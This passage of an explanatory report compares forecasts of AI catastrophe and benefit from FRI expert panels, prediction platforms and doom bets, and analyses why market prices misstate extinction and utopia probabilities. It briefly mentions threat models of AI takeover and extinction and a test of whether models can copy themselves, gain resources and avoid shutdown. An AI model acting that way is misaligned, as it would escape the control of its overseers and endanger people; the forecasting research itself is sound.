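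Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. It would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when the outcome was too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable would show the same pattern. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain that way.

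### A second attempt with 22 people

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a project about AI alone. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report choosing 11 sceptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people whom they expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They began their search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. The final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The gap is large mainly because FRI picked people who disagreed, so the medians do not show how common either view is.

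This format is called an adversarial collaboration. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, which makes it less likely that the disagreement in the XPT was just a misunderstanding. Yet the concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had reacted to recent AI progress.

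The project's narrow definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over billions of people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to see an AI takeover as more likely relative to a catastrophe of this kind, so the lower forecast did not reflect a more hopeful view of the future.

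The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Its median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 32 times the sceptics' (32% against 1%). The smaller ratio on the second question suggests that the sceptics' doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors account for part of the disagreement. But if the groups had differed only on that point, they would have given similar answers to the second question.

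Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the answer was no, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to about 23%. The sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but the sceptics gave that only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would bring a typical pair of opponents, who started 22.7 percentage points apart, about 1.2 points closer on average.

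In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions more systematically. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and helped them draw branching sequences of events, in which each outcome changes the probabilities of later events. The interviews produced 75 questions.

The two sides of the adversarial collaboration gave much closer forecasts when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. The table shows the median probability that at least one of these would occur in each period.

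| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Many of the sceptics, then, expected AI to be dangerous, but they thought the danger would come later and often stop short of extinction. Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little trust as numbers, but they show that forecasters can think extinction by 2100 is unlikely and still be fairly pessimistic about AI in the long run.

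### What forecasters were asked about good outcomes

FRI's accounts of the XPT describe no question about how likely AI is to turn out extremely well. In the nearest one, participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, a rate that would double it in about five years if sustained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 2% to 3%. In the adversarial collaboration, where the deadline was 2070, the medians were 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the sceptics. The lowest answer in the concerned group (15%) was above the highest among the sceptics (11.2%).

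In both projects, the group that saw more danger also expected far more growth. The AI experts' higher extinction forecasts may simply reflect an expectation that AI would change the world more, rather than general pessimism. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence similarly gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

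Still, the 25% isn't an estimate of how likely a very good outcome is, because the economy could grow at that rate for a few years before a catastrophe, or while most people gained little. Of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration, ten thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI this useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

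In the survey of long-term outcomes, participants also gave probabilities for futures in which powerful AI arrives and everything goes fine, including scenarios of high human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues' summary of the results gives the medians for several kinds of disaster, but for the high-well-being scenarios it says only that the two groups were within the same order of magnitude, and the figures are in an appendix. Orders of magnitude are useful for comparing 12% with 0.02%, the two groups' medians for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100. They are much less useful for comparing estimates of probable events, since 15% and 90% are of the same order of magnitude.

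The simplest explanation for why FRI asked about extinction and catastrophe but not utopia is that the organisers set out to study disasters. Karger said in the interview that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock took up the subject after Ord published *The Precipice*, a book of risk estimates, and the COVID-19 pandemic made such risks vivid. The relative ease of defining catastrophe may also have played some part, since the team spent about six months on detailed definitions, but Karger did not give that reason. He said the team did this work because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, and people cannot argue usefully about a probability if they have different events in mind.

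## One expert panel asked about both risks and benefits

In its tournament and its adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about disaster in great detail but hardly asked about good outcomes. It came closer to an even comparison in 2026, when it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the risks of AI in May and June and about the benefits in June and July. Both sets of questions used the same scenarios of AI progress. The median expert expects Americans in 2100 to live ten years longer if progress is rapid than if it is slow, but also puts the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by then at 10% if progress is rapid, compared with 2% if it is slow.

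### Who is on the panel

FRI launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, or waves. They were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI looked for people a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff at well-known think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

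Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90. That is long for an opinion survey but far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on the adversarial collaboration. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. As in the XPT, nobody can score forecasts about 2100 soon enough to award accuracy prizes for them.

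The people who agreed to join the panel differed from those FRI invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. FRI defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety or existential risk, so this group could plausibly raise the panel's risk estimates. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. But the first three waves had no question about global catastrophe, so this check provides little evidence about the later risk forecasts.

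### The slow and rapid scenarios

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scenarios and summarises them. With slow progress, AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. With rapid progress, it can do years of research in months or even days, outdo every freelance programmer and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, while robots can help in any home or factory. A moderate scenario falls between the two.

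Few panellists seem to expect anything like the rapid scenario by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's report on Wave 8, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist before 2100. FRI defined this as affordable AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The 10% chance of catastrophe therefore assumes a scenario that the typical expert considers unlikely.

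### What the panel expects to go wrong

For Wave 9, FRI asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to count, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

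These figures are lower than the XPT's median AI expert estimate of 12% for 2100, which did not assume rapid progress. The XPT's AI experts were few and had volunteered for months of forecasting about disasters, so the difference may reflect who took part more than any change of opinion since 2022.

The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each person's AI figure by their figure for all causes. For the median expert, AI made up about two-thirds of the total risk under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it will be involved in almost any catastrophe, including a war or a pandemic. On that view, the AI figure includes some risk from dangers that existed before AI.

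Forecasters considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been far less worried than AI experts about catastrophe and extinction, so their higher figure here suggests they doubt the scale of the worst outcomes more than they doubt that AI is dangerous. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

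FRI also asked about democracies becoming authoritarian, a harm that might kill nobody. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A dictatorship that AI kept in power forever could be an existential catastrophe, but this forecast covers only how countries will be classified in 2040, and some of those regimes might fall later.

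### What it expects to improve

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on Wave 10, the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted AI-discovered drugs would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Several others thought AI might reduce poverty itself.

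The median expert forecast that US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. Reaching 95 would be a rise of 16 years, compared with a gain of about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The median expert seems to expect rapid progress to continue that improvement, which might otherwise slow down, rather than to end ageing. Many forecasters added that the rich would gain more than the poor.

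The forecast gains in economic growth are concentrated in countries that are already rich. Rapid progress would more than double growth in advanced economies by 2050, to 5%. For developing economies, the central forecast is close to 6%, about their average in the 2000s, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%. Some forecasters feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that poorer countries could no longer rely on it to develop.

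Forecasters expected life satisfaction to hardly change in either scenario, and no group's median forecast was above 6.1 on the 0-to-10 ladder. They pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the world average much. That is a good reason to expect little change from ordinary events, but weaker evidence about a world in which machines outperform people at most work. Some who predicted flat or falling satisfaction did consider that world, and worried that people would lose their sense of purpose.

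### Why these forecasts give no probability of utopia

The risks and benefits in these two waves are hard to compare because FRI measured them differently. It asked for the probability that a catastrophe would cross a set threshold (a tenth of humanity dead), but for health and wealth it asked how large a quantity would be at a set date. Neither question measures how likely an extremely good future is.

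FRI's surveys also include a harm measured as a quantity and a benefit expressed as the probability of crossing a threshold. In Wave 9, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The Wave 10 forecasts included a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by at least 10% in 2050.

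Separate forecasts like these don't determine a probability of utopia. An expert whose median forecast for life expectancy is 95 sees about a 50% chance that it will reach 95 or more. Suppose that the same expert gives a 10% chance of growth of at least 10%, and that "utopia" requires both. The probability of utopia could then be anywhere from zero, if the two never occur together, to 10%, if every future with such fast growth also has such long lives. Adding a third requirement, such as a life satisfaction score of 7, would make the answer even less certain. Only a direct question about the combination would reveal what probability the expert gives it.

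Medians also largely ignore unlikely disasters. An expert might see a 5% chance that a catastrophe wrecks the economy before 2050, and otherwise think growth is equally likely to be above or below 5%. Including the catastrophe lowers this expert's median only to about the 47th percentile of their forecast for a world without one, which may be 4.8% or 4.9%. The forecasts of health and growth therefore mostly describe worlds without a catastrophe, and readers who treat them as the expected result of rapid AI progress will be too optimistic.

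### An illustration in lives

The two waves can still be compared with a rough calculation. The median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If the world has ten billion people and a catastrophe kills a tenth of them, that added risk amounts to 8% of a billion, or 80 million, expected deaths. Rapid progress also means 1.15 million fewer deaths from the three diseases in 2050. If that annual reduction continued for 50 years, it would prevent about 58 million deaths.

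On these numbers, rapid progress causes more deaths than it prevents. But the calculation is only an illustration, and basing a policy on it would be a mistake.

One problem is that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5%, 2% and 6% under slow progress and, in the same order, at 10%, 3% and 12% under rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, as in LEAP. But rapid progress adds 9.5, 1 and 6 points to the three experts' estimates, so the median increase is 6 points, not 8. With a 6-point increase, the expected death toll is 60 million, and most of the gap between harms and benefits disappears. Expected deaths also depend on the mean probability, which a few very worried experts could raise far above the median.

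The threshold matters even more, because a global catastrophe is anything that kills at least a tenth of humanity, up to and including extinction. If one catastrophe in five killed everyone and the rest killed a billion people each, the average toll would be 2.8 billion and the expected toll 224 million, not counting people who would have been born later. The calculation would also leave out a disaster that killed 5% of humanity.

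The benefits are just as incomplete, since the three diseases cause a small share of all deaths. Counting years of life shows how much this leaves out. A catastrophe that killed a billion people with 40 years left to live would destroy 40 billion years of life, and 8% of that is 3.2 billion. If 300 million Americans each gained the ten extra years that the panel forecasts for 2100, they would gain almost as much, 3 billion years, without counting any gains in the rest of the world. The assumption that 1.15 million lives would be saved every year for half a century is also a guess, because slow progress might defeat the same diseases a decade or two later. The gap between the scenarios may also differ from the effect of deliberately slowing AI.

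### How fast the economy might grow

Forecasters have given more information about the upper tail for economic growth than for any other benefit. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average. For the rapid scenario, each participant gave a central forecast, a low one with a one-in-ten chance that growth would be lower, and a high one with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. The table gives the median of each forecast for average annual growth in 2045–49.

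| Group | Low forecast | Central forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Public | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one that grows by 7% doubles in about ten. The AI experts' figures are close to the 5% and 10% that LEAP's median expert gave for advanced economies, while the economists' are well below them. The upper tail therefore depends a good deal on which experts are asked, even when they all assume the same technology. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less from how fast they expected AI to improve.

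The method of combining forecasts also changes the tail. When the researchers fitted a curve to each economist's answers and averaged the curves, the level of growth with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded rose from 7.0% to 8.43%. Averaging keeps the most optimistic economists' high forecasts, which a median discards. Some experts predicted growth well above 10%, but the researchers capped it at 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating, so the averaged curves don't show how high those forecasts went.

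Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 1% or less, well below the 2.4% of recent years. Economists mentioned people leaving work in large numbers, social unrest and existential risk as possible causes. Fast growth would not guarantee a good society. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households to rise from 71% to 80%.

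### A large impact could be good or bad

In Waves 1 and 8, FRI used a measure that covers both extremes, the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. A leading brand of windscreen wipers is at level 5, credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In Wave 8, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters' answers were almost the same.

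Human extinction would surely be at level 10, but an end to disease and poverty might be too, so the scale doesn't distinguish extremely good outcomes from extremely bad ones. At most, it gives a rough upper limit on their combined probability. If every such outcome matters at least as much as agriculture did, experts gave the two extremes together no more than a 35% chance by 2040. Even this limit is uncertain, because FRI asked about AI's "net impact", and some people may have subtracted the harms from the benefits before choosing a level.

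The same limitation affects the most striking change in Wave 8. Among the 264 respondents who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These higher expectations of AI could reflect more hope, more fear or both.

FRI separately asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Someone who expects slightly better public services counts the same as someone who expects a golden age, and a person can answer "very positive" while seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe. Answers to more specific questions were mixed. For example, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people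 better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. This fits the panel's later prediction of longer and richer lives that are hardly any more satisfying.

### The chance of each scenario, and an error in reporting it

Calculating an overall probability of catastrophe from the conditional forecasts also requires the probability of each scenario. FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. However, FRI's first report on LEAP, in November 2025, described the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

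In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) compared this to an election. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

The forum contributor titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). In an example adapted from that post, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will say that it did. The average share of panellists choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under FRI's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If FRI had penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the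 two results. So an expert who believed 23% might reasonably have written 36% or 20%, and readers can't infer what the experts believed from the published average.

Many respondents probably didn't attempt such a calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The published 23% may well combine answers to different questions.

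FRI had corrected its report by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers also defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast could never be scored, whereas FRI can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on the results. titotal accepted both points and noted that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions, but would have asked for people's own probabilities first and put the scored question second. That design seems better, since most readers want to know what the experts believe.

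Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress and may have raised people's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that respondents who expected slower progress could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Software has advanced quickly since. When Wave 8 opened in April 2026, the best AI models could complete programming tasks that take an expert an hour and a half with 80% reliability. Within three weeks, METR, the testing organisation, had measured a model that could manage tasks of just over three hours.

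In the study of economists, Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors asked for the chance that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, which is closer to a real probability. The average economist gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. These weights can be combined with LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, though the two sets of numbers come from different people. FRI's published highlights give the risk only for slow and rapid progress, so the result depends heavily on the risk assumed for moderate progress. The overall chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is about 3.1% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and about 6.9% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

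## Prediction platforms and betting markets

Users of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold, have estimated the probability of utopia, which FRI never asked LEAP's panellists to do. Both sites list the same five futures, with probabilities that add up to 100%. These include a world run by benevolent superhuman AI and a world in which AI causes human extinction. In mid-2025, Metaculus users gave the benevolent AI world a probability of 20% and extinction 16.5%. Manifold traders gave them 38% and 7% in one market, and 19% and 30% in another with the same options.

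Traders could not collect winnings after human extinction, and winnings might be worth very little in a world of unlimited abundance. The price of a bet on either outcome can therefore differ from the probability traders assign to it.

### How forecasts and trades become probabilities

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site asks users directly for probabilities and then combines them. Forecasters don't place bets, but they earn scores, medals and a public track record. For a yes-or-no question, the headline figure is the median forecast.

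Manifold's users trade shares using a play currency called mana. A share pays 1 mana only if its outcome occurs. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and Manifold displays a price of 0.38 mana as a 38% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to profit by buying at that price, and their purchases move the price towards 0.50 mana. People who stake more mana have more influence on the price, whereas a median of forecasts gives nobody extra weight for being confident.

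Real-money markets have so far provided little evidence about how likely utopian or catastrophic AI outcomes are. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known exchanges, bet billions of dollars a month, mostly on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found a few dozen AI markets with about $25 million of trading, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date. Predicting these correctly does not require knowing whether AI will turn out well.

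### Five futures in one question

The five options come from Aaronson and Barak's essay. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls and AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did. In "Futurama", AI remains a tool but changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better. "AI-Dystopia" has similar technology but also mass surveillance, job losses and deeper inequality. In "Singularia", godlike AIs treat humans well. In "Paperclipalypse", superhuman AI wipes out humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. The name refers to an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips.

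The table compares Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) with two play-money markets on Manifold. *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* will be settled by the site's moderators, and *Which AI future will we get?* by its creator. The figures date from different points in 2025.

| Future | Metaculus (230 forecasters) | Manifold, settled by moderators (77 traders) | Manifold, settled by creator (69 traders) |
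|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

In January 2024, a week after the Metaculus question opened, Paperclipalypse was at 11%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024). By the time the question had 245 forecasters, Futurama had risen to 30.6% and Singularia was at 19%.

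The two Manifold markets give similar probabilities that AI will become superhuman and independent of people. Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two scenarios in which it does, together have 45% in the moderators' market and 49% in the creator's. The markets differ on whether such AI would be kind. The combined probability is lower on Metaculus, at 36.5%, perhaps because Metaculus plans to settle its question on 1 January 2050, while both Manifold markets run to 2150. Aaronson and Barak note that humanity could move from one of these worlds to another, so someone might reasonably expect Futurama in 2050 and Singularia a century later.

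It is also unclear what would count as a correct forecast. Manifold's moderators will resolve one market in 2150 based on their own opinions. The creator of the other plans to use its prices as a guide, unless they seem mistaken or manipulated, and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". Traders in that market could win by guessing what other traders will think, much as participants in the XPT could win prizes by predicting one another's forecasts.

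Most questions about good outcomes on these sites don't measure how likely those outcomes are. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* has attracted 593 traders, far more than either five-worlds market, but its prices show only which explanation traders would favour if things went okay. "Okay" is a demanding standard here, requiring at least 20% of the best attainable value and no deaths or other awful fates for people now alive. Forecasters answering the 33 questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which cover life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), must similarly assume that AGI has not caused extinction unless a question specifies otherwise.

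### Why prices can misstate both extremes

A trader buys a Singularia share at price *p* and holds it until the market settles. The trader assigns probability *u* to utopia, *d* to extinction, and 1 − *u* − *d* to all other futures. The value of money in utopia relative to ordinary times is *m*, which is 0 if abundance makes money pointless and 1 if a dollar does as much good as it does now.

In utopia the trader gains 1 − *p*, which is worth *m*(1 − *p*) to them. In an ordinary future they lose *p*. They lose *p* in an extinction too, but that loss makes no difference, because they could not have spent the money anyway. The trader is indifferent between buying and not buying when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

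*um*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *u* − *d*)*p*

Solving for the price gives

*p* = *mu* / (*mu* + 1 − *u* − *d*)

If the trader agrees with the Metaculus figures (*u* = 20% and *d* = 16.5%), the price they would pay for a utopia share depends heavily on *m*.

| Worth of money in utopia (*m*) | Price of a utopia share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.79 | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 39% |

The price matches the trader's belief only when *m* is about 0.79. It is too high if money keeps its full value, because it excludes the futures in which everyone is dead, and too low if money loses most of its value. An *m* above 1 is less intuitive, but it would apply to someone who expects a small sum to buy far more good in utopia than it can today.

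A share that pays only if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing to a trader who holds it until the market resolves, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect. A bet against extinction pays in every future in which the trader is alive.

Readers cannot infer a belief from a price without knowing *m* and *d*. Someone who puts utopia at 27% and extinction at 30% would pay a utopia price of 38% if money keeps its value. Someone who puts utopia at 51% and extinction at 7% would pay the same price if money loses half its value. The market's own extinction price doesn't help, because the payout problem distorts it too.

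### Traders with other reasons to buy

If every Manifold trader reasoned in this way, Paperclipalypse would trade at zero instead of 7% or 30%, so some people must be buying for other reasons. They may want to correct a number they consider misleading, even though they are sure to lose mana. This is plausible because mana is cheap, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets described such markets as "mana-weighted polls". But someone who wanted to frighten or reassure the public could move the price just as cheaply. With real money, anyone who pushed up the extinction price would give a profit to whoever bet against them, and the profit-seekers could probably afford to continue for longer.

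Another reason is that traders can resell their shares. A trader who buys at 7% can profit by selling at 12%, long before anyone knows whether humanity survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers AI-caused extinction very likely, created a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 that refunds everyone in 2027. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared it with an ordinary market on nearly the same question and found a price of 13% in Yudkowsky's market and 5% in the ordinary one. In another snapshot, the prices were 12% and 7%.

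The payout problem would produce a gap in this direction, but Yudkowsky's market may also attract people who share his views. A refund also doesn't make the higher figure accurate. On the last day before the refund, nobody has a financial reason to make the price match the real chance of extinction, so earlier traders are only guessing what later traders will pay.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* will be resolved by a poll in which its creator asks experts in 2100 how high the risk really was in 2023. The price was 38%, with only 17 traders. Winners could collect, but the experts would all be survivors, and living through a danger might well affect how large they think it was.

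### Decades of waiting and a few dozen traders

Long waits for settlement can keep extinction prices too high even when traders are sure they will survive. Suppose an extinction share that settles in 24 years trades at 7%, and a trader thinks it should be close to zero. A bet against extinction costs 93 mana and returns 100 if humanity survives, a gain of 7.5%, or about 0.3% a year. Almost any other use of the money would pay better, so the trader doesn't bet and the price stays too high. *scrooge mcduck's Shortform* makes this point about Manifold's long-run extinction markets.

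The payout problem pushes the extinction price down, but the long wait can hold it up, so market prices do not necessarily understate the risk. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone from Manifold mentioned lending traders the mana they have tied up as a solution. This could reduce the burden of waiting, but it would not help anyone collect after extinction.

Thin trading makes the numbers erratic as well. These are prices from the creator-settled market at four points as it grew:

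| Traders so far | AI-Fizzle | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5% | 23% | 22% |
| 51 | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| 55 | 0.7% | 34% | 9% |
| 69 | 6% | 19% | 30% |

Singularia went from almost four times as likely as Paperclipalypse to about two-thirds as likely. AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% as the number of traders rose from 51 to 55. That drop took roughly 350 mana of trading, about a third of what Manifold offers a new user for free. These swings are little evidence that informed opinion changed.

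Even obvious contradictions between market prices can persist. Manifold traders at one point put the probability of human extinction from any cause before 2030 below that of extinction from AI alone. In a busy market, someone would correct this by buying the underpriced share and selling the overpriced one. On Manifold, that trade would tie up mana for years, and no one could collect on the underpriced share, since it pays out only if humanity is extinct.

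### Loans that nobody repays after doomsday

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist gets the money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky said he made the bet partly as a joke, in the hope that Caplan's record of never losing a public bet would help humanity.

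Yudkowsky must repay twice what he received, which would imply that he put the chance of doom at 50% or more only if he valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017. Most people prefer to have money sooner. Someone who values $100 now as much as $200 in 13 years, a discount of about 5.5% a year, would break even on this deal even with no chance of extinction. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

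*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) reports Caplan's new bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. A loan that doubles in under four years is better evidence of the borrower's beliefs. The table gives the lowest chance of extinction at which a borrower would break even, assuming the new loan lasts exactly four years.

| Borrower's yearly discount on later money | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
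|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Even these figures assume that the borrower could not borrow elsewhere at a lower rate. A bank loan would also go unpaid after extinction, so a pessimist who can get a lower rate from a bank should borrow there instead. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years. This is some evidence that pessimists are less certain than they sound, but someone who gives extinction a 20% chance still expects an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

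The borrower's motive may also have little to do with profit. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar, earlier bet, in which Colbourn accepted €10,000 and which runs to the end of 2027. He thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. People that far apart could agree on almost any odds, so one can infer very little about either belief from the terms. In the discussion of the bet, participants also valued it as a public signal of how serious they were.

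Optimists might want such a loan too, because if money is nearly worthless in utopia, repaying a debt there would be almost no sacrifice. Someone who saw a 50% chance of utopia and no chance of extinction could break even on Caplan's terms, just as a pessimist could. A willingness to borrow may therefore reflect an expectation of either utopia or extinction, which also makes it harder to infer either expectation from bond yields.

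### Betting on nearer events

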